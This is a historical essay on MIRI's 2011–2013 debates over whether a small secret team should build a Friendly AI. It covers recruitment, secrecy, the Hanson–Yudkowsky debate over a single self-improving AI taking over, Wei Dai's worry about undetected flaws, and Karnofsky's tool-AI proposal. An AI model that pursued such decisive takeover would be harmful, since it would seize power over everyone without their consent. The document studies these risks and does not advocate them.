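The evidence for this is an exchange of comments on LessWrong. Someone with inside knowledge claimed that politics would probably keep the institute from doing effective Friendly AI research for some time. One of the people the institute had approached replied that they had refused for mostly personal reasons and did not know why the others had refused. When pressed, the critic agreed that the hiring attempt had been a good one and had not failed because of politics. Neither mentioned how many people the institute had asked or what it had offered to pay,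 so we can't tell whether a better offer would have worked.

The job should have been easier to fill than the one Yudkowsky had been describing since 2003, because a recruit would have worked on theory rather than on a program that could kill everyone. But people who liked the theory could work on it at home. Wei Dai wrote on LessWrong that he studied philosophical questions because they interested him, and that they happened to be relevant to Friendly AI. If he had wanted to build a Friendly AI, he wrote, he would certainly have wanted secure funding, a full-time team and a building. The institute also had unpaid research associates working on related problems, so it was getting some of the research it wanted from people who had no need to join it.

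### The plan of August 2011

In February 2011, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky would attend that year's general AI conference at Google, where he hoped to make the connections he needed to build a Friendly AI team "down the line". In 2004, Yudkowsky had considered it relatively straightforward to keep an AI's goal fixed while it rewrote itself, but by 2011 how to do this was one of the institute's main research questions.

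The Singularity Institute released a strategic plan on 26 August 2011, which it described as part of an effort to be more open (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2011). The *Strategic Plan* (Singularity Institute, 2011) gave the institute's mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", without saying who would create it. The institute would solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, attract people and money, and run itself better, but the plan included no step for building an AI. To find researchers, staff would visit universities, mathematical olympiads and the contests run by TopCoder, a competitive programming company.

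If donations stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI research, and the institute would invite four to eight more research associates. If donations grew by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers. At roughly $100,000 each, they would take less than half of the extra money. The rest was for large prizes, workshops, visiting professors, and a two-week summer programme for young people who had qualified for the American olympiad training camps or had shown similar talent.

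Muehlhauser, by then the director, reviewed the plan the following summer. The institute had added half a dozen associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, a few of whom worked full-time on papers and other projects. He had never expected the institute to be solving the open problems of Friendly AI by the end of 2012. The staff had put much of their effort into starting the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation to take over the institute's training in reasoning. Donors were anxious for the institute to move from building a movement to doing research, and Muehlhauser wrote that he had been fighting for this since he became director.

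### What the best people would work on, and what they would cost

In December 2011, Muehlhauser answered supporters' questions on LessWrong, where he posted as lukeprog. One asked what the institute would do if someone as capable as Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, offered to work on Friendly AI full-time without pay. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, lukeprog (2011) replied with a list of problems, including how an AI can keep the same goal when its picture of the world changes.

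Suppose programmers build an AI to protect a lake, and its model of the world includes lakes as basic objects. The AI then learns physics and switches to a model that describes the world as molecules, with nothing labeled "lake". It needs a way to decide which molecules its goal now refers to, and whether they are still the lake after some evaporate and rain replaces them. If it decides badly, it might protect the original molecules wherever they go and let the lake dry up. Proving that the AI never changes its goal would not help, because the goal's wording stays the same even when the AI can no longer tell what it refers to.

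Muehlhauser wanted to explain such problems in full technical detail but said the institute was short of researchers and money. Tao might therefore have had to start by working out exactly what the problems were.

Muehlhauser thought that if the institute had $100 million, it would make its case in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, physicists, AI researchers and formal philosophers, and pay the ones it convinced to work together in one building. It would also hire administrators like Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

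Carl Shulman, one of the institute's researchers, made a similar comparison in a LessWrong discussion at about this time. Wei Dai had asked whether Yudkowsky's years of essay writing had produced even one full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Shulman answered that more and more talented people were becoming interested, and some were taking doctorates in AI, but there had not been much of a team or research programme for them to join. He was fairly confident that, with plenty of money, he could assemble "pretty competent" researchers from people he already knew.

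He was less confident of finding enough world-class talent to make up a large share of the people working on general AI. He noted that the Manhattan Project had 21 past or future Nobel laureates. AI was attracting much less of the world's scientific talent than nuclear weapons had, so a small team could still make a large difference, but he thought the institute had a long way to go. His answer also suggests that able people had no team to join, and that the institute could not form one until several of them joined at once.

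In January 2012, Muehlhauser estimated the cost in a second set of answers (Machine Intelligence Research Institute 2012). Employing ten top researchers on academic salaries for ten years would take tens of millions of dollars, because the institute would be competing for mathematicians with hedge funds, Google and the US National Security Agency. If the total were $20 million, each researcher would cost $200,000 a year, twice as much as a researcher on Yudkowsky's salary.

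He wanted a permanently funded post for each of them, so that they could commit their careers to the problem. If an endowment pays out 4 per cent a year, a post costing $200,000 a year needs $5 million invested. Ten posts need $50 million, more than fifty times the institute's income in 2011.

A supporter also asked what the institute would do if general AI were at most ten years away. Muehlhauser replied that if only the institute and its backers had good reason to believe this, it might keep the analysis private and ask them for enough money to speed up its work. If everyone believed it, hundreds of well-funded projects might start, and building a Friendly AI before they finished would become much harder. The institute might then have to give its safety research to other developers, although the research would work less well on systems they had not designed to be Friendly. So in January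 2012 the director still saw building Friendly AI first as a possible strategy, provided that few others were competing.

### Six qualities and five steps

In June 2012, in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser called preparing to host such a team a key part of the institute's strategy. Its members, whom he nicknamed "superhero mathematicians", would have to be:

1. highly intelligent, probably at the level of an olympiad medallist in mathematics, because they would need to invent a lot of it;
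2. trustworthy, because other people could misuse much of what they discovered;
3. altruistic, because the fate of humanity might be in their hands;
4. hard-working and determined;
5. so committed to reducing the risk from AI that Google or a hedge fund could not hire them away, along with what they knew;
6. unusually rational, partly to avoid philosophical confusion.

He thought that almost nobody already qualified, especially given the commitment he required, so the institute would have to develop suitable people itself. It would start by finding people with mathematical ability, which seemed the hardest quality to change. It would teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed to both. It would then choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those, try them out for three months, and keep the best few.

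A companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, described how the institute might meet such people if it had the money. It could sponsor contests and keep a database of conversations that its more mathematical supporters could have with promising students. Each student who showed interest would then have another person to talk to. A written list of open problems might attract students who didn't care about AI risk but liked hard puzzles.

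Muehlhauser did not think it was obvious that the institute should host a Friendly AI team. He argued that the preparations were worth making anyway, because a better-run institute and a supply of gifted, committed people would help with almost any strategy. This was sensible given the uncertainty, but it also let the institute keep preparing without deciding whether it wanted the team. One commenter objected that the preparations would make other AI developers pay less attention to the institute's safety warnings, because they would see it as a potential competitor.

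### How many would be left

Changing the invented figures for olympiad medallists shows which of these conditions matters most. Suppose there are 300 new medallists a year, or 6,000 over twenty years. If the institute persuades 2 per cent of them that AI risk matters enough, 120 are left. If 10 per cent of those would make it their career, 12 are left. If 20 per cent of the 12 are trustworthy and have good enough judgement, the team has about two members.

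The rates multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the team, but some could rise further than others. Accepting everyone at the last stage would give a team of 12 but defeat the purpose of choosing carefully. Persuading 10 per cent of the medallists, instead of 2 per cent, would also give 12, without lowering any standard. Persuading 0.2 per cent would probably leave nobody. The persuasion rate matters most, because the institute could hardly have known it to within a factor of ten and because it was best at persuading people.

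The Institute could also look beyond medallists. Muehlhauser said he had meant people of medal-winning ability, whether or not they had a medal. Paul Christiano, a research associate who had won a silver medal, wrote that most people at that level have none. If there were four such people without medals for every medallist, the 6,000 candidates would become 30,000 and the team would again have 12 members, but somebody would have to find them. Christiano defended contests as an early sign of ability, with fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before research careers begin.

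Other commenters doubted that contest training was the right preparation. One argued that technology mostly comes from inventors rather than mathematicians, and pointed out that the Wright brothers' most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. Another thought that students fresh from a contest would need five to ten years to learn how to do research. Someone replied that the institute could use those years to interest the students in rationality and AI risk. The delay was acceptable if AI was a long way off, as most of the staff believed. In January, five of them had estimated the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, and their answers ranged from 2045 to 2080.

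The competition for medallists may also have been weaker than Muehlhauser feared. A gold medallist wrote that in twenty years nobody had contacted him about a project that needed mathematical talent, and a recent silver medallist had heard from few employers. A computing medallist, however, often heard from financial firms and start-ups. These are only three people's accounts, but they suggest that the institute could have reached many mathematicians simply by writing to them.

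The qualities could also conflict. One commenter argued that a highly rational person would still be unsure how altruistic to be, and would stay ready to drop AI risk if the evidence changed. If so, selecting for deep commitment would exclude some of the most rational candidates. The commenter also noticed that the institute seemed to want one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and several mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. If the institute could not find another person like him, the commenter thought, that was reason enough not to build a Friendly AI team. The objection is serious because Yudkowsky had gone six years without noticing a fatal mistake in his own design.

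### Secrecy and credibility

Muehlhauser wanted trustworthy people because he expected them to work mostly on designing AI systems and less on Friendliness itself. If the team found a much better way for a program to form concepts, a careless developer who read about it could use it in an AI with any goal at all, making that AI more capable but no safer. In the December question session, Muehlhauser compared publishing instructions for dangerous AI to publishing the recipe for an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

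A commenter named bryjnar thought this left the institute with a dilemma. It had to show progress to attract money and researchers, but it considered the best evidence of progress too dangerous to reveal. Without that evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was making any progress.

Suppose, to use some more invented figures, that a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the institute is competent. If it would keep all its work secret whether or not it was competent, its silence would not change the donor's estimate. Now suppose it could publish safe work in a related field, and that a competent institute would produce an impressive paper half the time, but an incompetent one only 5 per cent of the time. Such a paper would raise the donor's estimate to about 53 per cent. If no paper appeared, the estimate would fall to between 5 and 6 per cent.

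Another commenter suggested roughly this solution, that the institute could prove its rigour on harmless subjects and let people infer the rest. But it had published few such results by 2011, so the same reasoning counted against it. The achievements that Karnofsky was waiting to see included patents, commercial products and publications, and he thought the institute's philosophical papers were of doubtful relevance. He also observed that many impressive people spoke at its Summit but few endorsed its mission. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider. (Karnofsky published a full review of the institute in 2012.)

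The secrecy affected recruits as well as donors, because a mathematician deciding whether to give up a career had no more information than a donor did. One commenter joked that if a donor asked who was working on the AI, the institute would reply that it was training high school students, because it could find no researchers it trusted, and that the project's leader had written an excellent Harry Potter story. Yudkowsky had in fact written a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction, and Muehlhauser had credited it with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money from the 2011 summer appeal. The appeal raised $250,000, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser* (2011), so the story may have brought in $50,000 to $60,000.

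Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism. He told bryjnar that he talked almost non-stop inside the institute about the need to publish, and that he wasn't sure most of the research was too dangerous to release. In the comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, a staff member had already denied that Yudkowsky ever wanted all research to be secret. This is hard to reconcile with the June 2012 statement that most Friendly AI work was AI design, which outsiders might misuse. Perhaps the staff thought their theoretical work at the time was safe to share but the later design work would not be.

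In January 2012 Muehlhauser named the lack of visible results as his own biggest concern. Some of the missing work was unfinished, and he had estimated in December that the institute had 30 to 40 papers' worth of ideas that nobody had written up. He preferred blog posts and working papers to academic journals, because journals could delay a paper by four months to two years and required dozens of hours of polishing. But avoiding journals gave up the outside check on quality that the critics were asking for.

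Muehlhauser took the Polymath Project as his model for fast research. In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. In 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments and solved it, along with a harder version. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky's posts on decision theory had produced similar collaboration, but more slowly. Unlike in a small secret team, strangers could join without a test of character, and everyone could see who was good at the work. If most Friendly AI theory could be developed this way, the institute would need to select people for trustworthiness only when it reached the dangerous part.

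Secrecy also required every member to stay loyal. One commenter argued that if the institute's safety depended on half a dozen people never taking their knowledge elsewhere, by its own standards it should not be building an AI. Another thought a former member at Google could usefully warn each side about what the other was getting wrong. The staff had also seen some value in such links. In February 2011 they had told Karnofsky, as a sign of outside recognition, that Google had hired a friend of their community for its general AI team.

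By early 2013 Muehlhauser was saying that the institute would decide case by case what to keep secret, and this remained its approach until it adopted a stricter policy in 2018. When a correspondent asked why anyone should expect the institute's AI design to be ahead of the others, Muehlhauser answered that it probably wouldn't be. He wrote that the institute could still try, and that it could also try to influence the people who would lead the field ten to forty years later.

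## The case against a small team, and the replies

By the time Muehlhauser admitted that the institute's AI design probably wouldn't be ahead of the others, critics had been saying so for years. Robin Hanson, the economist whose blog carried Yudkowsky's essays, made the argument at greatest length. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated there whether one small group could suddenly overtake everyone else, and MIRI later published their posts as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

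### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it unusually productive, even at improving tools. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he already had the key insights.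 Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

A secret team might gain only a small lead over the rest of the world. Suppose a tool needs 10,000 small insights. The rest of the world finds and publishes 5,000 a year, so it finishes in two years. A brilliant team finds 1,000 a year, keeps them secret and reads everything the others publish. It finishes in 20 months, only four months ahead, although it finds a fifth as many insights as everyone else combined. Without other people's insights, it would need ten years.

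Hanson based his model of growth on economic history. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Another such jump would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. So he accepted that growth might become extremely fast, but he expected a large part of the economy to speed up together. The first farmers and manufacturers gained a much smaller advantage over their neighbours than the first humans gained over other apes, mainly, he thought, because people had become better at copying each other.

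Yudkowsky was modeling a single mind whose improvements make it better at finding further improvements. Engelbart's tools helped his team write and share documents but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky called the missing quality "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its structure. He thought this difference helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

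In the same example, an AI starts at 1,000 insights a year, reads nobody else's work, and doubles its speed with every thousand insights it finds. The first thousand takes a year, the second six months, and the tenth less than a day. After 21 months the AI has found 3,000 insights, while the rest of the world has found 8,750. At about two years, both have found 10,000. The next 10,000 take the rest of the world two more years and the AI less than a day.

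That result requires the doubling to continue and the AI's improvements to stay private. If the improvements leak, everybody else speeds up too and nobody wins alone. Hanson listed leaks among the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. Another was whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on many small ones. If one choice with an even chance of success decides everything, a project scores either 0 or 100, but if a hundred such choices count for one point each, about 96 projects in 100 score between 40 and 60.

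Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added recursivity to it. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why past successes would help AIs more than they help human toolmakers. They debated again before an audience in June 2011. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still thought it "quite unlikely" that one team would find an innovation that took it from tiny to ruling the world in a few weeks. He won the audience's vote, but remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. In 2016, a blogger at the economics site Econlib also thought Hanson had the stronger argument.

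Hanson's case is strong for the period before an AI can do much useful work on itself, when a small charity has no advantage over anyone. Yudkowsky was mostly describing the period after that, but the institute had to get through the earlier one first, ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's own 2002 paper described a mind as many specialised parts with no single key, which fits Hanson's thousands of insights better than it fits a sudden breakthrough. The institute did not accept Hanson's conclusion, but it came to treat the rate of self-improvement as something to study, and the book ends with Yudkowsky's technical report on it. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that this work only set up the problem and showed how much more somebody would have to do.

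### Flaws nobody would notice

Wei Dai thought there was about an even chance that Yudkowsky was right about one project pulling ahead, but still opposed the plan. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argued in late 2025 that people could have seen at the time that the plan was bad, and that it would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy.

He worried most about what he calls illegible safety problems, hidden traps that a team could easily miss or fail to make clear to anyone else. If a design had 30 fatal flaws and the team had a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, it would catch them all only about 21 per cent of the time, and it would not know whether it had missed any.

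In 2011 Wei Dai compared proving that an AI is Friendly with proving that an encryption scheme is secure. Experts publish security proofs, and other experts have good reasons to look for mistakes, yet some schemes fail years later because the proof was wrong or made wrong assumptions about what an attacker could do. When someone pointed out that proofs of ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often, Dai replied that programmers can test an algorithm and can say fairly easily what it is supposed to do. He thought Friendliness was harder than encryption both to test and to define.

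So he saw no good outcome for a small team. A sufficiently cautious team would never be sure enough to launch the AI, which would make the project pointless, and a team that launched it anyway would be reckless.

Carl Shulman had replied in 2011 that one of the main reasons for organising a small team was to have a group that could stop if nobody could show its work to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Shulman cared less about members' scientific talent than about their judgement and motives. He wanted them to test whether the theory was workable before they wrote any code, and to start with the problems least useful to someone building an unsafe AI. With a team like that, he expected many attempts that would otherwise have ended in disaster to produce nothing.

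This argument covers only the flaws a team can see. Wei Dai answered that he feared the flaws a team would miss because it had a proof that was wrong. A commenter in the 2025 discussion thought events had supported Shulman, because MIRI later dropped a confidential line of research when it saw that the research would not work. But giving up failing work is easier than giving up work that seems to have succeeded, and MIRI never had a design that looked finished.

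Another commenter objected that experts build systems that are probably quite secure, and that the overconfidence of amateurs doesn't prove that an expert can never know a design is secure. Wei Dai partly agreed. He would have felt better about a design that thousands of first-rate researchers had examined for years or decades, as they do in the open competitions that set encryption standards. The plan ruled that out because it depended on speed and secrecy. Wei Dai's objection therefore succeeds against a small secret team, but leaves open whether a large public effort could build Friendly AI.

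### Whether the team would stay sane

Shulman's answer relies on the team members to restrain themselves. Wei Dai asked how anyone could ensure they would be sane enough to do so. They might overrate their own abilities, or be unwilling to let years of theoretical work go to waste. Their reputations would depend on the project continuing. And if most of them voted to give up, the others could leave and carry on elsewhere with what they had learnt.

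One safeguard would have been to let outsiders check the institute's reasoning, and Wei Dai urged it to publish the thinking behind its major decisions. Muehlhauser was trying to make the institute more open, but he said that an hour each with Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom would improve his thinking more than four hours spent writing for passers-by. He also feared that readers without the background would think he was crazy. Anna Salamon admitted that the practical reasons of this sort she had given for not discussing strategy in public were excuses. She said she had really wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcome she could not predict.

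When Wei Dai and Muehlhauser discussed the subject again in 2013, Muehlhauser suggested that the worry was mostly about "mission lock-in", where people continue a project because they have committed themselves to it. He did not think even Yudkowsky was confident enough to attempt a Friendly AI if evidence mounted that it might well turn out terribly.

Wei Dai said he was less confident of that, but more worried about everyone else MIRI was attracting. It was inviting talented people to work on problems it considered safe to discuss. He feared that some would find the problems interesting in themselves and move on to making AI more capable, and that their papers would draw in others who had never cared about the danger. If MIRI later decided the whole effort was a mistake, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?" Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky had suggested the three of them talk it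 over in person. Wei Dai looked forward to that, but warned that Yudkowsky was much better than him at arguing in real time, and that they should remember this if the conversation turned out one-sided.

Muehlhauser's other answer was that the research would show whether the plan made sense. By trying to solve parts of the problem, MIRI might learn how hard it was, what kind of researchers it needed and which results were dangerous. When Wei Dai asked what MIRI had learnt so far, Muehlhauser replied that it had learnt very little because it had not been doing this for long. That was reasonable for a group that was still undecided. But choosing sensible members was the only real protection anyone at the institute had described, and the people choosing them had the same stake in the project.

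### Untested philosophy and unasked permission

Wei Dai accused MIRI of "rolling their own metaethics", a phrase he adapted from programmers' warnings against inventing your own encryption. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Dai thought Yudkowsky was too sure that he had solved metaethics and, to a lesser degree, too sure of his decision theory. He argued that it was a bad idea for anyone to work out such questions against a deadline and build the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers still disagreed.

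CEV was supposed to reduce this danger, but the programmers would still have needed a philosophical theory of what counts as wanting something and why an AI should act on what people want.

One commenter asked why the opinion of professional philosophers should matter so much. Yudkowsky's essays had taught readers to reject popular beliefs when they had good reasons, and academic philosophy might be in such a bad state that its majority view was worth little. But the same commenter pointed out that being confident that almost everyone is wrong is different from being confident in one's own answer. This distinction supports most of Wei Dai's argument, because the designers of a Friendly AI would have to supply an answer.

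He also objected that if the plan had worked, a few people would at some point have been able to alter or destroy the world. He thought most of the world would have refused them permission if asked. He compared the plan with a public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

A commenter who defended a later, more limited version of the plan said a team should go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly and had followed a "sane and moral process" to decide how to govern the result. Wei Dai asked what this process was and whether anyone had written it down. The commenter called the problems very serious but said he would still probably tell the team to proceed in some situations.

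Under CEV, everyone would have had a share in deciding what the AI did, but only the institute would have decided whether to switch it on. The objection therefore holds unless an emergency left no time to ask anyone else.

### Whether every other plan was worse

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied because he felt someone ought to argue the other side. He described his comment as about 75 per cent his honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocate. As he understood it, supporters of building a Friendly AI had always thought the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse. Listing the plan's faults therefore could not defeat their case without a comparison with the alternatives.

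He compared it with a large international project on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Such a project would have a fairer procedure, but he expected it to rely on equally untested philosophy, overlook hidden flaws, and leave a few key people in a position to seize enormous power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI in the meantime. (He doubted Wei Dai's further charge, that the plan had encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to compete, and thought that publicising the subject was more likely to have done so.)

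Yudkowsky had used a similar argument in 2003, when he asked Bill Hibbard for an enforceable regulation. Hibbard (2003) replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that his case for regulation rested on how likely unsafe AI was without it, and that he did not claim to know all the details.

Byrnes is right that the team's risk should be compared with the alternatives. A team that gives its own AI a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would seem mad to launch it. But if a careless rival is about to launch one with a 50 per cent chance, the team reduces the danger by going first. If governments could stop both projects and bring the risk down to 10 per cent, launching would be mad again. However, the team would be estimating all three figures itself, and Wei Dai pointed out that people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless.

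Byrnes was pessimistic about a halt because he believes superintelligent AI needs ideas but not much computing power, in which case people can at most delay it. If it instead needs enormous computers, few organisations can build it and governments can find them, so a halt becomes a more serious alternative. His defence depends on much the same premise as the founders' original plan.

### Making people cleverer first

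As an alternative, Wei Dai suggested in 2004 that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and planning for intelligence amplification, which would become possible as technology improved. In 2011 he argued that humans seem at best barely clever enough to build any superintelligence. A Friendly one is harder, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the same level of intelligence were enough for both. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on it. If that effort went wrong, he thought, human values would probably still have some influence on the future.

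Justin Shovelain had been circulating a document that reached the same conclusion, and he told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen people who read it agreed or nearly agreed.

Yudkowsky had already considered this route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft he finished that August for a collection on global catastrophes. He argued that if AI was far harder than enhancing people, work on Friendly AI would do no harm, because the enhanced people would arrive first anyway. But if AI was easier, just as it is easier to build a jumbo jet than to inflate a bird to the same size, waiting could be fatal. He saw only a small range of cases in which deliberately not working on Friendly AI would help.

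He was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was either easier or safer than enhancing people, and wrote that he might "switch jobs" if he learnt of a better technique.

Wei Dai thought the comparison left out a likely case, in which unsafe AI is about as hard as amplification and Friendly AI is much harder. If the first two would each take 30 years and Friendly AI 60, people working on Friendly AI would not finish in time. If their work also drew enough talent away from amplification to delay it by two years, and enough of their results leaked to bring unsafe AI forward by two, unsafe AI would arrive four years before amplification instead of at the same time.

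Byrnes doubted that intelligence amplification would help even if it worked. Existing geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance the unsafe kind. If extra geniuses doubled the speed of all research, Friendly AI would take 30 years and unsafe AI 15, so unsafe AI would still come first. To change the order, the new geniuses would need better judgement as well as more intelligence. He did not think the two went together, and nobody yet knew how to select embryos for personality. A few thousand geniuses would not be running companies or governments either.

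This is a good objection to amplification on its own. But Wei Dai's proposal also included delaying AI, and that part matters more, because somebody has to hold AI back for decades while the children grow up. Anyone who could do that would also gain time for ordinary researchers.

The argument seems to have had little effect on the institute at the time. In September 2013 Muehlhauser wrote briefly about amplification for *AI Risk and Opportunity*, his series of posts on strategy, and treated it as one of several ways to improve the odds of a Friendly AI. In 2025 a commenter recalled telling people that amplification needed money and talent. They replied that MIRI was surely working on it already.

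### Karnofsky's review

Holden Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, and that May he asked Jaan Tallinn whether it had produced any papers or tools that would help make AI friendly. Tallinn said that he knew little of its research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem (GiveWell, 2011). Karnofsky published his full review on LessWrong in May 2012 and did not recommend the institute to donors.

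Like Wei Dai, he thought that an AI with a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had checked the theory behind it. New theories usually turn out to contain mistakes when people first use them, and this one would get its first real use in a machine that nobody could correct. He also thought the institute's reasons for expecting its work to matter depended on too many separate things being true.

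Karnofsky proposed an alternative he called "tool AI". Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. In the same way, a very intelligent tool would work out which action would best serve some purpose and show the user that action, its likely results and the other options. An "agent" would carry out the action itself. Karnofsky thought that a tool would be much safer and that developers would naturally build one first. They could then use it to study how to make an agent safe, so much of the institute's work might be unnecessary. He criticised the institute for never having considered this.

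Yudkowsky replied in June that hardly anyone else had considered tool AI either. Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and others had each told the institute that the solution was obvious, but each had a different one in mind. The heads of the leading AI projects, among them Demis Hassabis at DeepMind, did not think tool AI was the answer.

He also argued that the map is a misleading example. Drivers can judge a route because it is short and they know what they want from it. A plan to cure a disease might have a million steps, and a description of its consequences might fill a library. The program would have to choose which consequences to mention, and choosing well would require knowing what people care about, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. Yudkowsky thought an AI that only gave advice was one possible design among many, and that specialists in Friendly AI would have to judge whether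 it was safe.

This shows that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. A person who reads a plan has at least a chance to refuse it. Karnofsky's assumption that developers would be content with tools was weaker, because anyone whose program reliably picks the best action can save time by letting it act.

He was harshest about the institute itself. He found its arguments weak and its endorsements unimpressive, and thought its staff believed they were unusually rational but had achieved little to support that belief. Critics had said similar things before. In the 2011 discussion *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, one claimed that essentially no academics thought the institute was doing high-quality research. Someone replied by naming several who had found its work useful, including the philosopher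 David Chalmers, who regarded its decision theory as a major advance. The same person reported, however, that Chalmers was frustrated with the institute for not explaining this work to academics.

Muehlhauser accepted most of the criticism of the institute's management. He thought Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons it had not yet explained clearly in writing. His full answer appeared on 10 July. The reforms had begun before the review, since Muehlhauser had earlier described starting from close to zero on openness and preparing to put the institute's plans and tax returns on its website. The review gave him a public list of faults to answer, but it did not persuade him or Yudkowsky to give up Friendly AI and work on tools.

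### The time a proof takes

In 2013 Joshua Fox, who was sympathetic to the institute, pointed out that it was almost alone in working on Friendliness but had no lead in building AI. Other developers could use any rough method that seemed to work. The institute meant to finish a theory and then build only what the theory showed to be safe, so he expected one of the others to build AI first.

People at the institute had told Fox, as Yudkowsky told Shane Legg in 2008, that research on Friendliness was also research on how to design an AI. Fox replied that a theory of perfect intelligence is still a long way from a working program. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, needs unlimited computing power, and researchers had built only toy versions of it. The institute would have to take similar shortcuts, and each would make its program differ more from the design it had proved safe.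 In any case, a theory that takes ten years to develop helps in a race only if it saves more than ten years of programming.

Fox acknowledged one good reply, which was that if every AI built by rough methods was certain to kill everyone, even a small chance of finishing the theory first was worth pursuing. But he didn't think that outcome was certain, and he wanted the institute to develop imperfect safety measures for the imperfect AIs that others would probably build.

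By 2013 Muehlhauser agreed with him about the race. He told Wei Dai that he had always expected Friendly AI to be extremely hard and to need enormous resources, and that a non-profit had only a slim chance of building one before the rest of the world built AGI. He thought MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. He would prefer the first powerful AI, whoever built it, to have "120 points" of safety work behind it rather than 40.

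Wei Dai was not sure about even this. An AI that narrowly missed human values might be worse than one indifferent to people, because it might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. Muehlhauser conceded that this needed more study. He also suspected that Wei Dai's arguments were really aimed at Yudkowsky, who still said that October that the mission was to "just go do it".

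## 2013 to 2016: from preparing a team to publishing mathematics

When the institute revised its bylaws in early 2013, its founder, Yudkowsky, and its director, Muehlhauser, disagreed about whether it should ever build Friendly AI. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should attempt it, and that they had compromised on the wording of its mission. The institute had already changed that wording twice.

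| Year | Official purpose | Would the institute build an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Yes |
| 2007 | Developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI | Yes, by implication |
| 2010 | To "develop the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology | Not stated |
| 2013 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, publicity and advice and, "as necessary", by building one | Only if it has to |

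The first wording comes from the institute's tax forms, via the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2010 the institute had stopped mentioning that it would build anything, so the compromise brought building back as a last resort. The phrase "as necessary" left open who would decide when building had become necessary, so both Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser could accept it. Yudkowsky seems to have thought it already was necessary. Muehlhauser hoped it never would be, though he felt he had to stay open to the possibility as AI came nearer.

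MIRI did not always use that phrase to describe itself. Its 2015 blog post *AI and Effective Altruism* describes MIRI's mission as developing formal tools.

### The Summit, the name and the workshops

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He believed the institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford them. Six months earlier he had written that almost nobody on Earth was qualified for a Friendly AI team, but that was a different job. A researcher who publishes mathematics has to be good at it, but doesn't have to keep dangerous secrets or be trusted with the world's future, as a member of that team would.

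The newsletter also announced that Singularity University, a training organisation in Silicon Valley, had bought the Singularity Summit. The institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with the university (MIRI, 2013). It planned to spend the money from the sale on technical research and was looking for mathematicians and computer scientists, according to the press release in 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012). The sale may account for much of the income from asset sales on the institute's tax returns for 2012 and 2013.

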